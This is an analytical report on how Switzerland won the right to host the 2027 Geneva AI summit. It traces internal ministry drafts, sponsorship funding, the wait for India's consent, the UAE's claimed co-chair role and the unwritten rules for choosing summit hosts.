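On 11 February 2025, a Swiss government minister told journalists at the Swiss embassy in Paris that Geneva could hold a summit in 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. He said the Federal Council still had to discuss the idea, but that it would be a good way "to position Switzerland with its universities and companies".

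On the same day, Modi offered to host the next summit. The two proposals did not necessarily conflict, because Indian officials were then talking about a summit in 2025, which a Geneva summit in 2026 could have followed. Swissinfo does not report whether Rösti wanted Geneva to follow India or to host the next summit instead. By 27 May, the Indian organisers had told Swiss officials that India's summit would take place in early February 2026, and the ministries now proposed the first half of 2027 for Geneva.

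In the December draft, UVEK and EDA wrote that they had been in close contact since December 2024 with the Indian offices responsible for organising the New Delhi summit. This is surprisingly early, since France did not announce India's role as co-chair in Paris until January 2025 and Modi did not offer to host until February.

If the date is right, India may already have been planning its own summit in December 2024 and have told the Swiss about it. That would support the view that Modi's offer in Paris was not spontaneous. But the contact may also have begun during preparations for the Paris summit, through Indian officials who only later took charge of the New Delhi summit. A single date in a draft is not enough to show which happened.

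### Why did Switzerland want the summit?

One reason in the May paper was that UVEK and EDA thought Geneva's position as home to many UN bodies and other international organisations was under threat. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of the organisation's digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. Other countries, particularly in the Gulf but also in Europe, were attracting international organisations to their cities to gain influence over digital rules. The new US administration's policies were also shrinking the presence of international organisations in host cities, including Geneva. The ministries concluded that Geneva should use every opportunity to establish itself in digital policy, where they expected international cooperation to become more important.

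In public, the Swiss government gave milder reasons. Its June release mentioned Switzerland's role in the debate on AI, its strength in research and the importance of international law, but not New York, the Gulf or Washington. The government probably did not want to describe its partners as threats in a press release. Doing so would have been especially awkward later, when Parmelin's announcement in New Delhi named a Gulf state, the United Arab Emirates, as a partner for the Geneva summit.

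The ministries also wanted to promote Switzerland as a place to develop AI. They pointed to a large language model that the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL were training with partners. They hoped that preparing for the summit would encourage Swiss public bodies and companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, to use AI more. They thought the Paris summit had done this in France.

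UVEK and EDA made a foreign policy case that Switzerland could act as a bridge-builder. They worried that the idea of an AI race, and measures such as American export controls on chips, would divide the world into spheres of influence. Switzerland depends on exports and does better under common rules. The ministries thought Switzerland had earned a good reputation in this area since Geneva hosted a UN summit on the information society in 2003. They also cited the country's role as depositary of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the conduct of war, as a reason to discuss AI and human dignity there.

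Most of this explains why Switzerland wanted the summit more than why India should have chosen Geneva. The ministries observed that industrialised countries had dominated the first three summits and that, apart from India, few representatives of the Global South had attended. Holding the next summit in Geneva would return the series to a rich European country straight after New Delhi. Neither draft discusses how the Indian government might see this.

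### The option of not bidding

The May paper offered the Federal Council two options: hold a summit in Geneva or decide against it. UVEK and EDA devoted about three pages to the first option and two paragraphs to the second.

Their one argument for not bidding was that it would save money and staff time. On the other side, they argued that support for a summit had already built up at home. The canton of Geneva, ETH Zurich, the telecoms company Swisscom and the business association Digital Switzerland had all reacted positively and were willing to help, and not bidding would probably puzzle them. They also argued that Switzerland would miss a great chance to present itself internationally as a constructive force in AI, and Geneva as an important location for the subject.

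The argument about support at home is partly circular. Rösti had proposed the summit to journalists in February, so by May some of these organisations may have been responding to an idea the government appeared to favour. His remarks had also made it harder for the Council to reject the proposal.

The ministries also did not consider bidding for a later year or sharing the summit with another country, and they did not discuss what would happen if Switzerland bid and lost. They presented the matter as urgent, writing that the time had come to tell India clearly whether Switzerland was willing.

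### The decision of 25 June 2025

The Federal Council chose the first option on 25 June 2025. According to the December draft, the Council favoured holding a summit and would aim for Geneva in 2027, but the project could not require additional general federal funds.

This mattered because the summit was not yet fully funded. UVEK had promised CHF 2 million, and EDA had promised staff and services worth about CHF 1.4 million. They estimated the remaining gap at about CHF 2 million, to be covered by other departments' existing budgets, outside partners or both. In the May draft, they proposed that the summit would not take place in Switzerland if they could not close the gap by the end of the year.

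The Council's decision differed slightly from the ministries' draft. The ministries had proposed to report back by the end of 2025, but the Council gave them until early 2026. The rule against additional federal funds was also missing from the draft, so someone added it during the consultation or at the Council's meeting. The final minutes might show who insisted on it, but they are not in the file.

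To keep costs down, the ministries recommended a meeting of ministers rather than of heads of state and government. They argued that Geneva regularly hosts ministers' conferences, while presidents and prime ministers would add several million francs for security, protocol and hospitality. They conceded that a leaders' summit would attract more attention, as Bletchley Park and Paris had, but thought the difference would be smaller in Switzerland, which has no powerful president to put at the centre of the event. They also considered Seoul a ministers' summit, so Geneva would not be setting a precedent.

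On the day of the decision, Swiss officials seemed confident that India would consent. They told the news service MLex that they were in contact with their Indian counterparts to discuss "procedural steps" for an official announcement (*Switzerland expresses interest in hosting 2027 global AI summit*, 2025). India's consent took almost eight more months.

### Finding the money

The ministries began looking for partners before they knew whether Switzerland would host. Joël Mesot, the president of ETH Zurich, had told UVEK that companies and other organisations could close the gap within a few months, and offered to help. Swisscom and IBM had expressed interest, but nobody had discussed specific sums when the ministries wrote the May draft.

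The sponsors' brochure offered four levels of partnership, from CHF 5,000 to CHF 250,000 and above. Its timeline listed the official announcement of the Swiss summit for 20 February 2026, the last day of the New Delhi summit. The brochure did not mention that India still had to agree or that other countries might compete. It accurately stated that the Federal Council "would like" to hold the next summit in Geneva, but that wording was easy to overlook beside a dated announcement.

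By 19 December, UVEK and EDA had commitments of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society organisations. Of this, CHF 1.75 million was under contract or confirmed in writing, and CHF 750,000 was promised orally. The total was enough to cover the gap even if some of the oral promises were not kept. The ministries had limited the first round of fundraising to Swiss organisations and required every partner to have a sufficient link to Switzerland.

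Sponsorship created a separate difficulty because an accompanying list of benefits included a place on a panel in the official programme for the highest-paying sponsors. The Swiss Federal Council later said in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors' contributions would not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". A company that pays for a panel place gains a chance to speak at the summit, though not control over its agenda.

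### Waiting for India

The money was nearly in place by December 2025, but UVEK and EDA reported that India had not yet officially consented to Switzerland hosting the summit. They had seen "certain positive signals" from the Indian government, but did not describe them, and expected its decision only shortly before the New Delhi summit. They regarded the decision as India's because it was the sitting host.

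The ministries nonetheless asked the Federal Council to let the work continue. They had already held information events on 20 October for federal offices and outside organisations, and received more than 80 suggestions for topics. They did not want to settle the agenda yet because, they wrote, AI was changing so quickly that topics chosen then could be out of date within months. They also wanted to take the results of the New Delhi summit into account first.

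Switzerland asked to host the summit without offering a fixed programme. Nothing in the papers suggests that India wanted one or set any conditions. This resembles the case of France, which decided what its summit would be about after it had the role.

### How did Switzerland court India?

There was no formal application process, so Swiss officials tried to be useful to the Indian organisers and visible at their summit. From autumn 2025, EDA contacted the Indian government at several levels about the summit. UVEK and EDA wrote that Switzerland was asking for official consent through various channels and supporting India's preparations. Their examples were a co-chair position in India's working groups and a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026.

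The brochure for sponsors gives a different reason for Switzerland's help with India's preparations, which was to ensure continuity between the summits. Both reasons can be true, since a country that expects to host next has good cause to learn how the current host works. But the December draft lists the help, along with Switzerland's requests for India's consent, among the measures meant to put Switzerland in the best possible position.

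The ministries planned to launch a communications campaign for Geneva in Davos and make it most visible in New Delhi. They also planned a delegation led by the Swiss president. The presidency rotates yearly among the members of the Federal Council and carries little extra power, but a president could meet Modi as a fellow leader more easily than Rösti, a minister, could. By December the ministries were relying on the presidency to help win the summit, though in May they had treated the lack of a powerful president as a reason to hold a cheaper one.

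The draft budget of December 2025 has a separate heading for the "application process" to secure the summit for Geneva:

| Item | Planned cost (CHF) |
|---|---|
| Event at the World Economic Forum, January 2026 | 20,000 |
| Stand at the exhibition in New Delhi | 50,000 |
| Swiss event at the New Delhi summit | 30,000 |
| Travel to New Delhi | 30,000 |
| Total | 130,000 |

This was less than 3 per cent of the roughly CHF 5 million planned for the whole summit, and less than the CHF 155,000 set aside for an evening reception for ordinary guests in Geneva. The figures are for planned spending and leave out the time of the officials and diplomats who did most of the work, because the departments were to absorb that themselves. Switzerland planned to spend most of the money on making itself visible in New Delhi, and none of the items is a payment to the Indian organisers for the right to host.

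Some of these plans appear in later public documents. In *President Parmelin to attend summit on artificial intelligence in India* (2026), the Swiss government said the visit was also taking place "with a view to Switzerland's intention to host" the 2027 summit in Geneva. Parmelin's programme began with the opening of the exhibition and a visit to the Swiss pavilion.

One Swiss session in New Delhi was about Apertus, a multilingual open-source language model from ETH Zurich and EPFL. The programme notice from the FDFA (the English abbreviation for EDA) linked the model to India's aim of making AI available to more people and described the session as "charting a pathway toward Geneva 2027". The head of Bhashini, the Indian government's translation platform, was on the panel, and the president of the Swiss National Science Foundation was due to announce three new calls for joint Indian and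 Swiss research projects. The session focused on a subject where Swiss research and Indian policy overlapped, which the May paper had not done.

### Who were the rivals?

In December 2025, UVEK and EDA told the Federal Council that other countries were also interested in hosting the 2027 summit. Under the heading "competing candidacies", they did not name the countries or say how many there were. They responded by pressing India harder for official consent and talking to various countries that supported the Swiss bid.

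No known press report or official statement in German, French or English names a rival candidate. The United Arab Emirates is an obvious guess, because it got the 2028 summit and the ministries had already written about competition from the Gulf. Nothing on record shows that it asked for 2027, though, and it may have wanted 2028 from the start. If it did want 2027, India may have satisfied both countries by giving them consecutive years.

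It is also hard to tell how serious the competition was. The heading suggests there were other candidates, but the text below it describes only interest from other countries, and without a formal procedure it is unclear when interest becomes a bid. The ministries had a reason to mention rivals, since competition helped to justify a larger effort in New Delhi. But they were also asking for approval to continue, and warning that Switzerland might lose did not help their case, so they would have had little reason to invent rivals.

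The draft also does not name the supporting countries or explain what Switzerland wanted from them. They may have spoken to India on Switzerland's behalf, or only promised to welcome the choice once India had made it.

### The announcement in New Delhi

On 28 January 2026 the Federal Council confirmed that it intended to host. It said in a release that funding was secure and preparations were complete, but that "a final decision" would come at the New Delhi summit in February. The release does not mention any rivals or who would make that decision. Swiss readers could easily have assumed that their own government would make it, but the December draft had left it to India.

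The decision became public three weeks later, on 19 February, when Parmelin told a working session of leaders and ministers, including Modi and the Brazilian president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, that Switzerland was "ready to host the next summit in Geneva". Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he called the city "the epicentre of multilateralism".

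Although Parmelin's words sound like an offer, as Modi's did in Paris a year earlier, the Swiss government's release of the same day states plainly that Switzerland will host. PMIndia's *PM’s meeting with the President of the Swiss Confederation* (2026) is just as definite, reporting that Modi "welcomed the Initiative of Switzerland" to hold the next summit, with the Emirates hosting the one after it. It does not say that India chose Switzerland or turned anyone else down. Its wording credits the Swiss with the initiative, which leaves India in the more comfortable position of welcoming it.

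India probably agreed between late December and early February, some time before the announcement, though no published document gives a date. Parmelin and the Indian government gave the same order of hosts for the next two years, which the three governments must have settled beforehand. The Emirati foreign ministry had already referred to both summits after Parmelin's visit to Dubai on 4 February. If India agreed before 28 January, the Federal Council was holding back the news for New Delhi. The ministries had expected India to wait, and the date in their brochure for sponsors was wrong by only one day.

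### What persuaded India?

No Indian document explains the choice, but the Swiss campaign may well have helped. Switzerland had been in touch with the organisers for more than a year, had helped them prepare, and had most of its funding in place before India had to decide. It could also offer a city with conference halls, embassies and thousands of AI specialists already due to attend ITU's event. These were practical advantages because the series has no secretariat and the next host has to build an organisation in little over a year.

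Trade may also have played a part. An agreement between India and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland, came into force on 1 October 2025, the same autumn that EDA stepped up its contacts about the summit. Under the agreement, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein aim to invest $100 billion in India over 15 years, according to the Press Trust of India report in ThePrint. Modi and Parmelin discussed the agreement on the day of the announcement, and Parmelin met India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal. He also wanted a new treaty to protect investments.

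Good trade relations gave India a reason to please Switzerland, but they are not evidence that India traded the summit for anything. Neither government linked trade to the summit in its statements, and the ministries did not mention the trade agreement in either draft, where it would have been a natural argument. India also had little to lose from agreeing, because it had already hosted and would not have to pay for the next summit, just as France did not have to pay for the one after its own in 2025.

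It is unclear how much Switzerland's campaign mattered, because the strength of the other candidates is unknown. The campaign mattered a great deal if one of them had offered more than Switzerland, but if none had a budget or a venue, Switzerland would have been the safe choice even without a stand in New Delhi.

The Swiss government later treated the result as a success for its president. In February, it published a release under a headline about Parmelin announcing the Geneva summit. When the Federal Council linked to that release in August, it used a title in which he "secures Geneva as venue".

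### After the announcement

Switzerland secured the role of host before deciding on the content of its summit. The day after Parmelin's announcement, Thomas Schneider, an ambassador at BAKOM, told an audience in New Delhi that the Swiss had some ideas but had "not yet decided about the focus of the Geneva summit". Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, promised to build on the four earlier summits and avoid duplicating work under way elsewhere. He added that governments and others were already approaching the Swiss team with suggestions, which is an advantage a host has over a candidate.

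On 23 June, Swiss officials confirmed the name Geneva AI Summit. Katharina Frey, an adviser at the foreign ministry, said the name fitted the country's "core values of neutrality", as quoted in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). Rösti announced the dates on 6 July at the UN Global Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). In August, the Federal Council chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti had led CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for ten years.

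Swiss leaders stayed in contact with India after getting its consent. In October 2026, Parmelin met Modi in New Delhi again and called India a key partner for the Geneva summit, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026).

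## What does a co-chair do, and who gets the role?

No known official text sets out what the co-chair of an AI summit does, and the role differed greatly between the two past summits that had one. Britain helped to run both days of the Seoul summit. India's known contribution in Paris was two speeches by Modi. The United Arab Emirates says it will be the next co-chair, in Geneva, but the Swiss government has neither confirmed the title nor described the job.

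### Britain in Seoul

Sunak and Yoon co-chaired the leaders' video session for Britain and South Korea, and their technology ministers, Donelan and Lee, co-chaired the ministers' meeting in Seoul the next day. The leaders discussed innovation, inclusivity and the commitments from Bletchley Park, while the ministers' agenda covered safety, sustainability and resilience, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

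Britain had practical reasons to stay involved. At Bletchley Park, it had obtained commitments from AI companies about the safety of their models. The organisers of the Seoul summit invited a small group of industry leaders to report on how they were keeping those commitments, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and Britain was well placed to judge the reports because it had obtained the original commitments. In Seoul, 16 companies then agreed to take advice from governments when deciding at what point a model's risks would become unmanageable.

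A panel of experts announced at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, published its interim report on the science of AI safety to mark the opening of the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. Britain had launched the first such institute at the Bletchley Park summit. CSIS jointly credited the Korean and British organisers with securing the agreement.

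The two governments emphasised different subjects. Britain had promised discussions that would "focus on AI safety", while Yoon, in his opening speech, welcomed the wider scope that South Korea had given the summit. South Korea also had its own forum alongside the summit. Sharing the chair therefore did little to stop South Korea from pursuing its own interests.

South Korea probably needed the help, since it had only about six months to prepare and the meeting had grown in that time. It could use the Bletchley Park guest list and work with officials who had just organised a summit. It is unclear how the two governments divided the drafting or the cost.

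British officials also used the titles interchangeably. They called Donelan co-host of the ministers' meeting in one text and co-chair in another, and wrote elsewhere that both countries would "host" the summit. The work was the same in each case, so the title alone is poor evidence of what a second state does.

### India in Paris

According to the Embassy of India in Paris, Macron invited Modi to open the plenary session of the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 "as the co-chair of the summit", and Modi also gave a closing address. In his opening speech, Modi called for common standards to address risks and build trust, said that governance should also promote innovation, and offered to share India's experience with other countries. Modi was prominent in the programme, but a guest of honour could also have given these speeches.

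India's part in the preparations is much harder to establish. The heading of the final statement lists both countries as co-chairs, but no known account describes Indian officials running preparatory meetings or drafting the text. The embassy's summary of the day doesn't mention such work either, though it would have had good reason to publicize it.

In December 2024, the French presidency had spoken of working closely with India, so Indian officials may have done more than the public record shows. But if Macron offered the role only in January, India had a few weeks at most to influence the statement before a draft went to EU governments.

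France may have valued India's presence more than its work as co-chair. Having a prime minister from the Global South beside Macron made the Paris meeting look more representative, but UVEK and EDA still counted it among the summits that rich countries had dominated.

This is hard to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, which puts participation at more than a hundred countries in 2025. A meeting of that size must have included many poorer countries. The Swiss officials may have been thinking of heads of government and prominent speakers rather than everyone who attended.

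### Working groups in New Delhi

In New Delhi, foreign co-chairs served only in the seven working groups, which the Indian government called "chakras". Each group covered one theme, such as using AI for economic growth and social good. India chaired each one alongside foreign co-chairs, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The working groups brought together governments, international organisations and experts to identify problems, share good practice and explore policy ideas, according to Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru*, a notice for a meeting on 20 January 2026. A background note from PIB, the Indian government's press office, puts the number of countries involved at more than 100. A co-chair position therefore distinguished a country from most other participants.

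Switzerland held one of these positions while it waited for India to consent to the Geneva summit. The groups' co-chairs may well have influenced the New Delhi summit's content more than India influenced the Paris summit's, though they got less attention.

Swiss officials planned to use working groups too. In their draft budget of December 2025, UVEK and EDA set aside CHF 10,000 for online sessions of about five groups and CHF 75,000 for each group to meet once in Geneva. In their brochure for sponsors, they predicted that the groups would make concrete progress, such as declarations or agreements, before the summit. The papers do not mention foreign co-chairs, but Switzerland could easily offer such positions to governments that want a role in Geneva.

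### Outgoing and future hosts

Britain co-chaired as the outgoing host and India as a future one. Both choices make sense for a series without a secretariat, because an outgoing host can pass on what it has learned and a future host can watch the preparations from the inside before starting its own. But neither choice has become a custom.

| Summit | Previous host | Next host | Co-chair |
|---|---|---|---|
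| Seoul, 2024 | United Kingdom | France | United Kingdom |
| Paris, 2025 | South Korea | India | India |
| New Delhi, 2026 | France | Switzerland | None |
| Geneva, 2027 | India | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates, by Emirati accounts |

South Korea did not stay on as co-chair in Paris, nor did France in New Delhi. France did not co-chair the Seoul summit either, although Britain had named it as a future host six months earlier.

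India's role as co-chair also looks like preparation for hosting only in hindsight. Modi did not offer to host the next summit until the last day in Paris, weeks after France had announced that India would co-chair. If the two governments already had a private understanding, Macron may have wanted to involve the next host early. If they did not, the role gave Modi a good platform for his offer.

The Emirates would therefore be the first country to co-chair a summit when it was already known to be the next host, making it a clearer case of a future host joining early than India was.

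A country can provide continuity between summits without being named co-chair. Switzerland followed the Indian preparations through its working group, and India remains involved after its turn as host. The Free Press Journal reported that Swiss President Parmelin promised "continuity between the two summits and beyond" at a joint appearance with Modi in October 2026. He did not call India a co-chair, but he said Switzerland would build on India's efforts to give the Global South a stronger voice. He also pointed to the International Computation and AI Network, a Swiss-backed research network that aims to spread the benefits of AI more evenly.

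### "Partner" or co-chair?

The word "partner" comes from Parmelin's announcement in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. ThePrint reported that he used it in a sentence mainly about Switzerland's own summit. Swissinfo mentioned the plan to work with the Emirates but did not give the country a title.

Some Emirati coverage was just as cautious. The radio station Dubai Eye's *UAE to host AI Impact Summit in 2028* says that Parmelin announced the 2028 host and was interested in collaborating with the Emirates before the Geneva meeting. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, met Parmelin on the sidelines in New Delhi and said he appreciated Switzerland's "partnership interest". Neither phrase suggests that the two countries had agreed to share the chair.

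The state news agency WAM went further and claimed the title of co-chair for the UAE. Its report of 21 February, carried in full in Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), presented the two roles as leadership of consecutive summits and a sign of growing international trust in the country. Al Jundi, another Emirati outlet, went further still and said Switzerland and the Emirates would co-host the Geneva summit.

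There is no sign that the Emirates is helping to organise the summit. On 20 February, the day after Parmelin's announcement, Schneider said in New Delhi that Switzerland would be the host and wanted to collaborate "with all countries and all stakeholders", but he did not mention the Emirates.

In August, the Swiss Federal Council put UVEK in charge of the preparations, with support from the foreign and economics ministries, and made Gianotti responsible for overall coordination. The Council did not name a partner state, and neither did BAKOM two days later.

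The omission does not rule out a co-chair. France announced India's role less than four weeks before the leaders met in Paris. On the same timetable, Switzerland could wait until late May 2027. The Swiss government may also prefer to decide what the summit will cover before it announces a co-chair.

In October, almost eight months after the New Delhi summit, Parmelin said that Switzerland was still "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured". Swiss officials had apparently not decided what their partners would do. Parmelin had just called India a key partner, but no government has claimed that India will co-chair in Geneva, so Swiss officials do not necessarily mean that a country will share the chair when they call it a partner.

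The Emirati account could be correct. WAM speaks for a government that has to work with Switzerland for the next two years, and it would have taken a needless risk by claiming a title that the Swiss might publicly deny. No such denial is known. The two governments may have agreed in principle to share the chair and left the details for later. Or Emirati officials may have heard "partner" and chosen to interpret it as "co-chair". On present evidence, Switzerland has agreed to work with the Emirates on the summit but has not publicly accepted the country as co-chair.

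The Emirates' later publicity does not settle the matter. In July 2026, Omar Sultan Al Olama, the Emirati minister for AI, represented his president at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. WAM had quoted him in its February report on the country's two summit roles. Its account of the July visit, published in Al Bayan as *نيابةً عن رئيس الدولة.. عمر سلطان العلماء يشارك في الحوار العالمي للأمم* (2026), covers his speech and his meeting with UN Secretary-General António Guterres, but mentions neither the Swiss summit in Geneva nor the one in 2028. The omission may mean little, since he was attending a UN event. Still, Rösti announced the dates of the Swiss summit at the same gathering, and a future co-chair could have done something similar.

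The plan for 2028 is better supported than the title for 2027. The Swiss president, Modi's office and the Emirati government have all said that the Emirates will host, and no known later statement withdraws or changes that plan. The Emirates does not appear to have announced a city or dates.

### What would each side gain in Geneva?

Co-chairing would give the Emirates a leading position at two summits in a row, and its officials could learn how Switzerland runs one before organising their own. The Emirates could also promote its approach to AI governance. In July, Al Olama urged governments to focus on the effects of AI rather than on regulating the technology. He also promoted an Emirati plan to bring AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, into half of government operations within two years. He put equal weight on public trust, which would fit the Swiss theme of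 "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

Switzerland's interest in an Emirati co-chair is less obvious. It would give the summit a leader from outside Europe, from a region that has not yet hosted a summit. That might partly answer the complaint that the series was returning to a rich European country after New Delhi, though the Emirates is rich too. WAM said the Emirates wanted to build capacity in developing countries, which is a promise to help them rather than a claim to speak for them. If Switzerland mainly wanted to bring in the Global South, India or Kenya would have been a more natural choice.

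A partnership could also ease Geneva's rivalry with the Gulf states over international organisations, because a part in a successful Geneva summit would give the Emirates a little more reason to treat the city as a partner. UVEK and EDA did not make this argument, and a joint summit would not stop the Emirates from competing for those organisations afterwards.

The Emirates could also help pay for the summit, but there is no evidence that they will. The estimated cost of the main event rose from roughly CHF 5 million in December 2025 to about CHF 6 million by August 2026. Funding partners need a connection to Switzerland, though this rule might not apply to a partner government. The Federal Council mentioned no foreign contribution when it published the new estimate.

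### A deal over 2027?

If the UAE competed for the 2027 summit, it may have received the 2028 summit and a co-chair role in Geneva as consolation. This is conjecture, and no known source confirms it.

The timing gives some support to the idea of an agreement between rivals. The Swiss draft of 19 December 2025 did not mention the Emirates as a partner, a co-chair or the host for 2028. Two months later, Parmelin called it both Switzerland's partner and the 2028 host. An agreement in those weeks would explain why the partnership appeared suddenly.

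It would also explain why the 2028 host was public so early. India had about 12 months' notice before its summit, Switzerland had 16, and the Emirates will have had at least 22. But governments may simply find it useful to know who comes next. Britain also named two hosts at once in 2023, and there is no sign that South Korea and France had competed for the same summit.

The Swiss draft also makes a deal between two rivals seem less likely, because it refers to interest from several countries, and giving the Emirates the 2028 summit would have satisfied only one of them.

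The Emirates may have been one of the unnamed countries that supported the Swiss candidacy. In that case, its role in 2028 might have been more a reward for that support than compensation for losing. Parmelin's visit to Dubai and his announcement of the 2028 host fit this explanation as well as they fit a deal between competitors.

Switzerland's vagueness since then is slight evidence against a bargain that included the co-chair title. If the Emirates had given up a claim to host in 2027 in return for a shared chair, they would have had good reason to insist that Switzerland announce this clearly. But they might have accepted less once they had a summit of their own.

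The Swiss papers released so far end before the decisive weeks. Records of Parmelin's talks in Dubai, or of Switzerland's contacts with India in January and February 2026, would be most likely to show whether the Emirates were a rival, a supporter or neither.

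## Who decides, and by what rule?

The sitting host has the strongest say in who hosts next, although its role has ranged from arranging the choice to accepting another government's proposal. Separating three steps that news reports tend to merge makes this role clearer: a government decides it is willing to host, another state consents, and someone announces the result.

The Swiss process took almost eight months from the first step to the last. In Paris, Modi offered to host the next summit and announced it in a single sentence, and the Indian broadcaster NDTV's *India To Host Next AI Summit* (2025) reported the French confirmation the same day.

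| Host | Own decision to offer | Consent of another state | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | Date unknown; unknown whether it offered or Britain asked | Britain, date unknown | Britain (Donelan), 1 November 2023 |
| France, 2025 | Date unknown; unknown whether it offered or Britain asked | Britain, date unknown | Britain (Donelan), 1 November 2023 |
| India, 2026 | Date unknown; by one report, India made a proposal to France before 11 February 2025 | France, in public on 11 February 2025; date of any private agreement unknown | India (Modi), 11 February 2025 |
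| Switzerland, 2027 | Federal Council, 25 June 2025 | India, in public on 19 February 2026; date of private agreement unknown | Switzerland (Parmelin), 19 February 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | Unknown | Unknown; India and Switzerland both accepted the plan in public on 19 February 2026 | Emirati foreign ministry, 4 February 2026; Switzerland (Parmelin), 19 February 2026 |

Official texts suggest different answers to whether Britain asked France to host or France offered. In the chair's summary, the UK Government wrote that South Korea "has agreed to co-host" and that France would follow, which suggests that Britain had asked. In an Élysée background text of 7 February 2025, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), French officials wrote that France, at its president's initiative, had built on the British and Korean summits "by offering to host". But France had accepted the role six months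 before the Korean summit took place, so the French account is at least imprecise about the order of events. British officials may have been just as imprecise in using the word "agreed".

### From British to Swiss announcements

In 2023 Britain announced that South Korea and France would host the next two summits. Since then, leaders of the incoming host countries have made the announcement themselves, Modi for India in Paris and Parmelin for Switzerland in New Delhi. Parmelin also named the Emirates as the host for 2028, though the Emirati foreign ministry had published the plan two weeks earlier.

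The Swiss case shows that the power to choose had not passed from the sitting host to the incoming one, because Parmelin was announcing a decision that his own government's officials had described as India's. The change in who announced the next host probably has more to do with publicity. Britain had just started the series and needed to show that there would be more summits, while Modi and Parmelin each had good news for an audience at home.

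### How did Swiss officials describe the process?

The two drafts by UVEK and EDA contain the only known official descriptions of how the series chooses its hosts, and the descriptions differ. In May 2025, the ministries described an informal process with "a kind of troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, but did not explain what each of the three did or whether one of them could refuse a candidate.

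In December, they wrote that it had become established practice for a summit's host country to have a say in where the next one takes place. The German verb, *mitbestimmen*, means to take part in a decision, usually with others. They then wrote that India was holding the 2026 summit and "consequently decides" on the venue for 2027. That does not follow, because a country can have a say without deciding alone.

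According to both drafts, there was no formal procedure and the sitting host took part. The drafts differ on who else took part. The May troika would have included France, as the previous host, but France has no role in the December draft.

The practical difference was smaller than it looks, because in May 2025 Switzerland had only two troika governments to consult, India as the sitting host and France as the outgoing one. The third seat belonged to the next host, the role Switzerland wanted. UVEK and EDA proposed to approach only India. They may have spoken to France as well, but nothing in the draft suggests that they thought they needed its agreement.

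A bidder in Switzerland's position could understandably think that India decided alone. By December, Switzerland had a city, a rough date and most of the money, and was waiting only for India. The phrase also suited the draft's purpose, because the ministries were asking the rest of the government to approve continued work, including a larger effort in New Delhi.

But they had also sought talks with countries that supported the Swiss candidacy, which would have been of little use if India ignored everyone else. So "has a say" is probably the more accurate of their two statements.

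The "established practice" was also very new. By December 2025, only Britain and France had taken part in choosing later hosts, because France had already been named the next host when South Korea held its summit. The ministries were generalising from three choices, two of which Britain had announced in the same speech. Still, they had been in contact with the Indian organisers for a year and may have learned from them how India saw its role.

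In its public release of January 2026, the Swiss government said the final decision would be made "at the next AI summit in Delhi", which could suggest that the governments meeting there would vote. It also said that "all parties involved" were committed to going ahead, but did not name them.

### Four possible rules

At least four rules could lie behind the choices made so far:

- The sitting host picks its successor.
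- The past, present and next hosts settle the matter together.
- A willing state that can pay gets the summit by default.
- The participating states approve the host.

### Does the sitting host pick its successor?

This rule fits South Korea and Switzerland well. Britain arranged and announced the Korean summit, and Switzerland spent months seeking India's consent. The rule also fits India if agreeing to a proposal counts as picking, since there is no sign that France compared several candidates.

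The official language does not show how much the sitting host did to choose the next one, because diplomats can "welcome" a decision they made, accepted or only heard about. In the joint statement published by the Embassy of India, Paris (2025), France "welcomed India's hosting of the next AI Summit". A year later, according to PMIndia, Modi "welcomed" the Swiss initiative. The participants at Bletchley Park had also "welcomed news" of the next two hosts, whom they apparently had no part in choosing.

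France and the Emirates don't fit well with a rule that each host picks its own successor. Under that rule, South Korea would have chosen the host for 2025, but Britain had announced France before South Korea's turn began. Switzerland would have until June 2027 to choose the host for 2028, but the Emirates' turn became public while India was still host. Switzerland may have helped to make that choice, whereas South Korea inherited France as its successor.

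A weaker version of the rule fits all five cases. No state has become host unless the government then organising a summit at least accepted the choice. In the Emirati case, Modi's office added "to be followed by the UAE" to its sentence welcoming the Swiss plan, so India had accepted the order of hosts, whether or not it had chosen it. The weakness of this version is that it would be hard to break, because a government could hardly use another country's summit to announce itself as the next host if the organisers objected.

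Officials also tend to describe the change of host as a transfer between two governments. Britain wrote of handing the baton to South Korea. In July 2026 the Swiss ambassador to India, Maya Tissafi, noted the handover from Modi's summit to Parmelin, according to *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva*. This wording is only weak evidence that the sitting host picks its successor, because people would probably talk the same way about any series that moves from country to country.

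### Do three hosts settle it together?

Britain, South Korea and France all had to agree to the plan for South Korea and France to host later summits. They could not have acted as a troika of past, present and next hosts, because Britain had no predecessor in 2023 and the other two were the countries being chosen.

For the New Delhi summit, the three would have been South Korea, France and India. No known document shows South Korea having a part in that choice. For Geneva, they would have been France, India and Switzerland. France worked closely with India on the New Delhi summit and could easily have given its opinion, but there is no record that India asked for it or that France supported Geneva.

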